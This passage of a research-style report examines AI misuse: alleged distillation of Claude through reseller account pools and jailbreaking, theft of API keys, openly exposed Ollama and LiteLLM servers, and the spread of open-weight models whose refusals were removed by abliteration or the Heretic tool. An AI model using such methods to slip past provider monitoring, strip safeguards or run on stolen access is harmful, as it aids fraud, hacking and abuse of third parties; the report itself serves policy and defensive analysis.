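The companies have said little about the account networks. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state-linked Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer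 a question sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, says Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, but he objects to rivals doing it without permission.

The US government made a similar accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum describing industrial-scale campaigns, run mainly from China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises it. Kratsios conceded that the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the originals, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage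 to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September, the same week as Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. This answers the charge that distillation is improper in itself, but doesn't address the fake accounts or the customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded.

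Moonshot has responded in more detail, but to a narrower accusation. In July Kratsios accused it of using Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Anthropic had in fact announced Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3, which is still a short time to train a frontier model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, credited K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3's release but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

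Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But according to the September report, Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Moonshot could therefore be right about Fable and still have run the campaign Anthropic describes.

### How much the laboratories gained

Independent researchers mostly agree that distillation helps but doubt that it explains the success of Chinese models. In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but did not consider it a crucial factor in their performance. His judgment about DeepSeek is out of date if Anthropic's July figure is right.

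From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap but not close it. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

The main reason for doubt is that laboratories now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. The attempts must be the model's own, so Claude's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mainly provide a good starting point. DeepSeek had already shown that it could train a reasoning model without copied answers, though less efficiently.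 Chinese laboratories could also pay experts at home to write examples, as American laboratories do, but copying a model is far cheaper. The author acknowledges that Zyphra also distils other companies' models.

Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt the independent laboratories most because large technology companies have their own data. If Xu is right, the laboratories gain time and money from the resellers but could build competitive models without them.

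Anthropic rates the benefit higher, reporting from its own research that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges barely cover those subjects, while the original model's safeguards do not carry over. This second finding is its strongest reason for treating distillation as a safety problem, since Toner describes the conduct itself as a breach of contract. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding, so outsiders cannot compare them with the independent estimates.

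### Mass market or purpose-built scheme

Qian objects that Anthropic's February report and the White House memorandum both treat the resellers' proxy networks as something a few Chinese laboratories designed to extract American models. She argues that the laboratories are a small part of a much larger retail market. If she is right that they are customers of an existing market rather than its builders, stopping them would not end most of the trade.

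Her criticism applies more to the memorandum than to Anthropic, because the February report had already described the resellers as commercial services with other customers. However, it included almost nothing about who those customers were or why they were buying.

The September findings support parts of both accounts. Shared account pools, relays with a dozen unrelated customers and vendors selling transcripts all fit the market Qian describes. MiniMax's alleged shell company was purpose-built, but it apparently worked by attracting ordinary customers. A lab that wants real conversations has a reason to sell access itself, so the same reseller could be both a business and a collection scheme.

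### Could they have run their own accounts?

Zhipu's campaign suggests that a laboratory does not need an enormous network of accounts. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, which rotated through 273 accounts in that time. If those accounts carried all the traffic, each averaged more than 1,000 exchanges a day. A large company could afford to register a few hundred or a few thousand accounts and replace them when Anthropic banned them. It would still need foreign identities, phone numbers and payment cards. It could not use a foreign subsidiary instead, because since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate.

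The resellers had already solved those problems for their retail customers. Buying from them saved the laboratories time and effort. Alibaba, for example, could move to another pool after a ban. But the other users Anthropic identified in Alibaba's accounts were rival laboratories, and a few industrial buyers may be able to keep a pool in business without students and hobbyists. The February network is the only direct evidence of a laboratory's requests being mixed with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic detected that network anyway, though campaigns that hid successfully would not appear in its reports.

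Ordinary users are harder to replace as a source of conversations. A laboratory can register accounts, but it would have to pay people or use models to invent the varied, half-finished problems that programmers bring to Claude. But a large laboratory has an alternative to the resellers in its own customers' requests, which Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi allegedly used. SenseTime's purchases are the clearest case of a laboratory using conversations from other companies' customers.

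The dating-app studio also had alternatives. It used some accounts that its employees held directly along with the resellers' accounts, but it would have needed many more to send its millions of messages. The scientist drafting a grant application had only an hour's work to do, which hardly justified building a network, and a relay offered a ready-made account. However, another researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve managed without a relay. That researcher connected through a rented server in the United States, used an anonymous email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

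## Stolen keys and unprotected servers

Some accounts in resellers' pools belong to companies that do not know their access is being resold. When a company builds a closed model into its software, the software sends an API key with each request. The key is a string of characters that works as a password and identifies the account to bill. A thief with a copy can use the model at the owner's expense until the owner or the provider cancels the key.

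The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024, after large language models (LLMs). It estimated then that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, according to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has since seen charges pass $100,000 in a day and reach $1 million at some organisations, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case, studied by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker took over a cloud account and sent nearly 200,000 requests to its AI models in two minutes.

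### How keys leak

Anthropic says stolen access most commonly comes from legitimate customers who exposed their own keys by accident. These customers left keys in public code on GitHub, mobile apps, websites, chatbots, and Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A developer who puts a key inside a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs the app.

Thieves search for these mistakes automatically. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and other passwords. If only one app in 10,000 contained a working key, the search would still have found 180. Ordinary developers publish so many products that thieves can find keys this way even if nearly all developers are careful.

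Demand for cheap access creates buyers for stolen accounts and also leads to some of the thefts. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Criminals in this trade have begun to specialise. Mandiant distinguishes those who break in from those who run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and resell it to other criminals. Anthropic describes brokers who sell keys to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out and then replace it.

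### What a stolen key gives

According to Anthropic, someone holding a stolen key can sell it, use computing power that somebody else pays for, and hide their identity, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. Unlike the shared resources in the reseller market, this computing power belongs to one customer, who can cut it off.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used stolen AI keys for computing power and as cover. They took the keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to run further attacks, in which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. The operator who had scanned the Android apps also worked on his online shop for stolen payment cards.

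The affiliates probably did not need the stolen key to access Claude. Anthropic says they switched existing attack work onto victims' keys, so they already had another way to run it. Anthropic also banned accounts associated with them. The key saved them money and made their work harder to trace, but the attacks might well have happened without it.

The activist mentioned earlier, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, depended more heavily on stolen keys. In spring 2026, the French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A program searched public containers for working keys and rotated requests among them, which mixed the activist's traffic with the key owners'. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political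 opinions. The activist then combined stolen records with data from older breaches in a dark-web search engine, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

The stolen keys were probably more useful to the activist for staying hidden and active than for saving money. An individual could have bought a Claude subscription, but it would have left payment details, and Anthropic could have ended it with a single ban. If one stolen key had been cancelled, the activist would still have had the others.

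A stolen key also gives weak cover. An anonymity network hides a user among many others, but a stolen key hides them only within one customer's traffic, and only while the extra requests look plausible for that customer. A bill of $100,000 in a day would attract attention at most companies. A reseller may accept that risk and use up the key quickly, but someone who wants to stay hidden has to use each key less.

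Some thieves want access that is not for sale. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers, then switched from his own keys to the stolen ones. In a follow-on campaign, he attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Anthropic says that all the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. It has an interest in saying so, although leaks like the ones it describes are common.

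### Servers that answer anyone

Organisations and hobbyists can avoid API keys by running open-weight models on their own machines. Many use Ollama, a free program that downloads a model and answers requests from other software. Ollama has no built-in password check, which is usually harmless because a standard installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But the usual way of running Ollama's official Docker image opens it to outside connections, and online tutorials often tell people to change this default so they can reach the model from another device. Without a firewall, the server will then answer anyone on the internet, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild*.

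LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to many models, accepts outside connections by default and checks keys only if its operator sets a master key, according to Zenity Labs, a security research group. Many operators who set one keep the placeholder from the instructions, which attackers know to try.

A gateway often holds keys for several providers, so attackers can steal them all from one unprotected gateway. Anthropic saw attackers extract keys from companies' LiteLLM systems. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI system, and found that the intruders wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could make money from.

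### What the scans counted

*Silent Brothers* is the best-known survey of open Ollama servers. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, conducted it with Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News reports that a little over 30% were in China. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

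The scan recorded which machines replied, which models they offered and what those models could do, but not who used them. The count could include machines that only scanners ever contacted and whose owners never noticed the open connection. It could also include decoys that researchers set up to respond like Ollama servers.

The total of 152,137 addresses also covers a full year. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found only 13,254 addresses on an average day. Just over a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Many home connections change address, so one computer can appear in the total several times. The daily number grew from 10,473 at the start to 16,059 at the end. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 20,000 from the search engine Shodan, while Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts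 the number at about 300,000. The daily counts are more relevant to somebody looking for a server to use today, though Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port and would have missed servers on others.

Just over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's survey advertised tool calling, which means their models can generate requests for actions such as running a command or searching a database. The software that calls the model normally supplies the tools and carries out the actions, so a host can advertise tool calling without being connected to any other system. SentinelLABS takes the figure as a sign that many hosts are connected to other systems, and ranks open servers with tools as the most serious risk it found, but the figure is a better guide to how many of these servers an outsider could use to run their own agent.

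The models were mostly small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit compression, which lets a model run on modest hardware but somewhat lowers its quality. A capable misuser who finds one of these servers gets something much weaker than Claude, and could run the same model at home on a good gaming computer. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules, though a visitor to any of the other hosts could supply such instructions too.

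### What visitors did with open servers

Researchers can observe abuse with honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do. Elzer and colleagues ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days between June and September 2026 and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated checks to find the servers and list their models. A typical address sent two or three requests, while one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. Some visitors tried to break into the server, install cryptocurrency-mining software or direct the model to use tools. The decoys had no real model and gave only simple prepared answers, so anyone who wanted computing power would soon have left. The logs are therefore better evidence of how many people look for open servers than of how many go on to use them.

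*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how the security company Pillar Security traced some of this searching to a business. Scanners looked for AI systems that did not require a password. Computers linked to a website called silver.inc then tested what the systems could do, typically two to eight hours after public scans had found them. Silver.inc advertised on Discord and Telegram, offering access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. The researchers attributed the operation to a person using the name "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in the greeting on the site's administration page.

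Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, only some of them from silver.inc. By late January 2026, about 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc.

The tests on decoys show where silver.inc looked for computing power, but not where it got everything it sold. Access to closed models could have come from stolen keys, or from an unprotected gateway or company chatbot with a paid account behind it, but not from an Ollama server running a small open-weight model. Silver.inc's discounts were smaller than the roughly 86% that Qian found typical among Chinese resellers, so theft does not necessarily lead to the lowest prices.

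In June 2026 Sysdig recorded an operator in India using an open Ollama server without going through a reseller. The operator connected the server to an automated hacking tool, which sent the model a description of a target and prompted it to choose each step, from identifying weaknesses to breaking in and extracting passwords. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the operator returned two days later. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig captured the tool's design and watched the operator improve it.

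All the targets were on private networks. Some were practice applications the operator had set up, and others were in an address range used by Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. Clark says that the operator's intent is unclear and that the tool may have a legitimate use, though using the server without permission is illegal in itself. The operator might have been a student or a professional tester who wanted free computing.

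The tool's requests suggest what the operator would have used without the open server. It requested seven models, including three commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not offer. Clark concludes that the operator had pointed a tool designed for paid services at a free server. Three of the other four models were small enough to run on a personal computer. The open server probably saved the operator from paying for a service or hardware, but it was not the only way to run the tool.

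Zenity Labs found a more worrying case in March 2026, when a visitor to one of its decoys tried to use it to run Strix, an AI agent for security testing, against a real French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Two other visitors prepared decoys for similar work but didn't give them a target. It is unknown whether the auction site had agreed to a test, but a tester with permission would have little reason to use a stranger's server and reveal the target to the server's owner.

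SentinelLABS warns that attackers could also route malicious traffic through home servers so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. The server itself would then have to contact the targets. In the Sysdig and Zenity cases, the operators' own software was set up to do that, and the server only had to supply the model's answers. Using these servers let the operators avoid a provider's monitoring but did not hide where their attacks came from.

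### Which fix suits which problem

Replacing a stolen key does little good if the thief can steal the new one too. In another scheme that Anthropic describes, criminals used fake AI service websites to trick visitors into installing software that stayed on their computers and kept collecting new credentials. Developers can prevent many leaks by keeping keys on their own servers instead of inside apps, and by scanning code and containers before publishing them. If a key is stolen anyway, a spending limit reduces the damage as long as it takes effect quickly. A monthly budget warning doesn't help against 200,000 requests in two minutes. A limit does less against someone like GTG-50029, who used many keys a little each, so owners also need to look for requests that don't match their own software.

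An Ollama server has no password by default, so a misuser doesn't need to steal one. The owner can restrict the server to a private network or put a password check in front of it, but waiting for thousands of owners to do so seems unlikely to work. Xu and colleagues looked at servers running versions of Ollama with any of five known security flaws, and found that between 0.43% and 2.90% upgraded while keeping the same address. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software. A safer default in new versions could spread this way too, without requiring each owner to learn about the problem. It would make Ollama slightly harder to set up, which is a drawback for a program that became popular partly because it is easy to use.

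Cloud companies could notify many of the remaining owners. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposure all belonged to cloud or hosting providers. SentinelLABS, by contrast, classed 56% of its hosts as being on telecoms networks, which include home internet providers. The results are compatible because Xu and colleagues gave more weight to servers that stayed online longer. Notices from cloud companies would therefore reach many of these servers, but few of the home computers that are online only some of the time.

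Some owners leave a server open on purpose, for friends, students or the public. A scan cannot show whether the owner meant to share it. SentinelLABS calls the 1.46% of hosts with 20 or more models "public libraries", but the name refers only to the size of the collection. Closing a deliberately shared server would defeat its purpose, but the owner can give each known user a separate key or, if the server is open to strangers, limit how much each visitor can use. Cohen and Fogel recommend usage limits and monitoring for public services. Many people run their own models for privacy, and limits suit them better than monitoring because they work without anyone reading the requests.

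## Uncensored language models and the people who repackage them

Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse some harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training. More than a thousand hobbyists, companies and small teams have deliberately removed refusals from models and published the uncensored versions. Redistributors, most of whom never remove refusals themselves, then convert these models into files that run on ordinary computers.

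### From release to application

An account called huihui-ai published a version of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight programming model, with refusals removed. Removing refusals means changing a model's weights so that it answers requests its developer trained it to turn down, and the most common technique is called abliteration. A redistributor called mradermacher then compressed huihui-ai's version and published the result, which had 35,200 downloads in a Hugging Face listing.

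Compression lets more people run the model. Its weights consist of about 31 billion numbers, called parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 62 gigabytes, far more than a typical home graphics card can hold. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to about 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle.

The last step is to connect the file to an application, often through Ollama, the program running on the exposed servers described earlier. Ollama can download a model by name, so a developer can put an uncensored model into a chatbot without knowing who removed its refusals or how.

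Uncensored models still refuse some requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion. The test measured only how often the models complied, so it doesn't show that a small model's instructions would work.

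### Counting models and copies

In September 2026, researchers at 10a Labs, an AI security company, mapped this supply chain in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026). They searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", including Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort them into categories. These included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 per original), 547 models made by merging others, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

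Individual cases vary widely around the average. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, more than nine for each. Removing refusals and repackaging models are mostly the work of different accounts. At least 1,055 producers removed refusals, 61% of them only once, and just 24% also redistributed models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. Their count looks much larger than Garcia and colleagues' mainly because it includes 8,647 compressed copies, without which it falls to 2,951. If Garcia and colleagues had also combined originals, copies and merges, their total would have been 12,182.

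The two totals are close partly by chance, since the studies cover different periods and define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training. The most popular model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released without such training. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of demand for models that someone has altered to stop refusing requests.

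Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified models with 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Both figures exceed the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times. His search terms also included "roleplay", which doesn't always mean that a model is uncensored. Still, the comparison suggests that uncensored models are numerous but account for a small share of open-weight model use.

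### The redistributors

Garcia and colleagues estimated how much of each redistributor's output consisted of uncensored models:

| Account | Uncensored copies | Share of all such copies | Uncensored share of the account's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 80% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | 74% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | 6% |

RichardErkhov, a student developer, converts models in bulk and has published more than 26,000. A few are uncensored because he converts so many models of every kind. This is incidental help, meaning that a small part of a general service happens to be useful to misusers. The true uncensored share may be lower than 6%, since 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4%.

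Uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output, though it also converts mainstream models such as DeepSeek-V3. The account, which describes itself as a team, invites the public to suggest models for conversion, and Garcia and colleagues counted about 3,000 discussions in its request system. Its output therefore partly reflects what users ask for.

The 80% figure may be too high, however. It implies that mradermacher had published only about 3,600 models in total, which seems low for a partly automated operation when RichardErkhov had published 26,000. If Garcia and colleagues undercounted the ordinary models, mradermacher's help is more incidental than it looks. Triangle104 is a clearer case of deliberate selection, because it picked models whose descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring.

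None of this shows that the redistributors meant harm. Those who seek out uncensored models may be serving novelists or people who enjoy adult role-play. But they have more reason to expect some misuse than redistributors who convert models of all kinds.

Quant Factory shows how a general service can end up helping a harmful one. It lists 1,421 models, including many ordinary ones, and takes requests. Lin and colleagues linked two of its files to Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. Both were compressed versions of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, and Muah.AI had renamed them to hide where they came from. Some of the service's role-play prompts reportedly involved child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibits such prompts and had started removing them, but some of their creators got around the rules.

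Quant Factory's ready-made files saved Muah.AI some work, but Muah.AI probably didn't need them. It charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month for membership, so it could have paid someone to compress the models. Hugging Face also has a free tool that converts models automatically.

### What happens when a redistributor disappears

Garcia and colleagues call redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain because a few accounts do so much of it. They argue that deleting an original model has little effect once copies exist under other accounts, in other formats and in Ollama's library. Lin and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other hosting sites.

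It is less clear that removing a large redistributor would work better. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They say copies of its models remain elsewhere but not how many, and they did not measure whether downloads fell or moved to another account. An earlier redistributor, thebloke, made many popular compressed models and then became much less active, but the number of uncensored models kept growing. This suggests others can take over the work.

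### Faster removal, easier installation

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works internally. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the process. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original uncensored models published that month. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

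Heretic explains much of this rise but probably not all of it. It was used to make a little over half of the new originals, or roughly 180 a month. The remaining 150 or more a month are still well above the old average of 89. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic, since about a fifth of all originals had no indication of the technique used. Growth may also have begun before the release, which the old average would not show.

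On GitHub, where developers share code, the number of new applications using uncensored models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic could not have started it.

Garcia and colleagues attribute the growth to easier installation, especially through Ollama. Of the 1,643 applications they found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin was used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library includes it and a developer can install it with one command. Few application developers will use a public model that nobody has compressed or added to such a library.

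The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. AI coding tools also improved quickly in 2025, so people may have published more small applications of every kind. The study did not compare applications using uncensored models with those using ordinary ones, a comparison that would help separate the two explanations.

### What people built

Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. They classed the rest as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents.

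A single AI classifier made these judgments. Nobody checked a sample by hand, and the study gives no error rate. The counts of models and copies have the same limitation, but it matters more here because an application's purpose is often open to interpretation. For example, a program that looks for weaknesses in a website could belong to a criminal or to the website's owner.

Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues and classed only 14, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler. The reviewers considered most of the others benign. The two percentages measure different things, since Garcia and colleagues also looked for hacking and fraud tools and used a newer sample. But the gap shows how much the result depends on who classifies the applications and what they count.

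Few of these applications seem to have large audiences. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. A group of 109 built on huihui-ai's models had 4,264 of those, which leaves an average of fewer than five for each of the rest. Stars don't measure use directly, because a criminal could use a program without starring it. Still, the number of malicious applications is a poor guide to how many people use them.

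Commercial demand also adds to the supply. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to ordinary and uncensored models, paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model for its customers. Hobbyist redistributors then made 73 copies, which made the model easy for anyone to run. On GitHub, 77 projects use either that model or Venice's API, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. If the imitation uses the API, it depends on Venice's service rather than the free copies.

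### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues also studied commercial websites and underground forums. They confirmed that 52 websites used models on their list. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered sexual role-play. The researchers call both kinds of service malicious, but sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is lawful in many places. The ten hacking services are better evidence of criminal use, though some of their customers may be testing their own systems.

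On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. One user shared a script and recommended several free models, two of them in a compressed format that redistributors commonly use. This tutorial comes closest to showing that criminals use the hobbyists' work, because it relied on files that anyone could download.

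WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, may not have needed the work of people who remove refusals from models. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open model from before refusal training was common, which had no refusals to remove.

Other evidence is anecdotal. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), republished from the US broadcaster NPR, reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was recommended Heretic. These cases show interest, but not that a model helped anyone carry out a crime. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Garcia and colleagues traced an uncensored model to a particular victim. Such a link would be hard to find, because a model running on a private computer leaves no record with a provider.

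### How much ordinary models refuse

An uncensored model offers a misuser less if ordinary models already answer harmful requests. In a 2026 pilot test, counter-terrorism researchers put prompts about terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was harmful but still answered it.

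Two of the 27 models were uncensored versions of open-weight models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all the models, compliance was 17% when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when the stated purpose of the same request was research.

A misuser who is willing to lie can therefore get a lot of help from an ordinary model, and an uncensored one spares them the failed attempts and rewording. The test allowed only one prompt per request, and someone who kept trying would probably have got more out of the ordinary models, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Ordinary models would still refuse some requests, and a closed model's provider might notice the attempts.

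### Why ordinary users want them

Most people who want fewer refusals are not planning a crime. In Lin and colleagues' data, 3,446 models were advertised for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Another 390 covered medical advice or anatomy, where a refusal can leave a reasonable question unanswered. A model could appear in more than one group.

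Security work is the clearest professional use, because a tester may need to write an attack to check a defence. World Wide Technology, an IT company, publishes an abliterated Qwen model through the account of its cyber range, a practice environment for security staff. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that makes money by removing models' refusals, and says this helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. According to NPR, police could also use uncensored models to simulate terrorist attacks.

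Weidmann's reason for offering Heretic is more political. He told NPR that he finds it stifling for a few companies to decide what AI may discuss, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. He compares a model to a search engine, which criminals can also use. The comparison fits requests for facts better than requests for a working program or a tailored plan, which a search engine doesn't write from scratch.

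Some benefits come from open weights in general, not from removing refusals. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that open weights give users a model that a provider cannot change or withdraw, and make some kinds of safety research possible. It also warns that nobody can recall the copies once people have them, a risk that is part of the wider debate over whether to release weights.

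### Could skilled misusers do it themselves?

The main objection to blaming producers and redistributors is that a skilled misuser doesn't need them. Someone who can run a hacking operation can probably remove a model's refusals, especially with Heretic, and compress the result. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) put a similar point to Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey. Woodward accepted that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but said there was a gap between that and offering the models to everyone without restriction.

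The objection is strong for small models, which make up much of the supply. In Garcia and colleagues' study, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A capable group could uncensor one of these without much trouble, so a ready-made copy saves little work. But uncensoring a model themselves now often means using Heretic, which is also free public software. A group that ignores every uncensored model on Hugging Face may still depend on tools that other people made for lawful purposes.

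Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, so ready-made uncensored versions save more work with large models. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is capable enough for an uncensored version to matter. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic researchers tested it in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, after the researchers removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request.

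Several uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 are already on Hugging Face. In early October the site took down one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but another from the same uploader remained available to users who accepted certain conditions. The uploader says this second version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A skilled group could save time by downloading it but would still need computers powerful enough to run it.

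A weaker uncensored model can also be useful alongside a stronger ordinary one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced basic malware with an uncensored model, then developed it into ransomware with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Weaker uncensored models are therefore more relevant to skilled misusers than their abilities alone suggest, although those misusers could also have written the first version by hand.

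People without such skills gain more, since they could not have done the work themselves. For some of them, the models' encouragement may be a greater danger than the information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful praise, and that he worries about the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

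## Image-model add-ons and sexual deepfakes

Hobbyists also modify open-weight image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They usually do this with an adapter, a small add-on file that lets a model produce a new subject or style. Many people made adapters for art styles, cartoon characters and products. Others used the same software and websites to make images, some of them sexual, of real women without their consent.

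### How an adapter works

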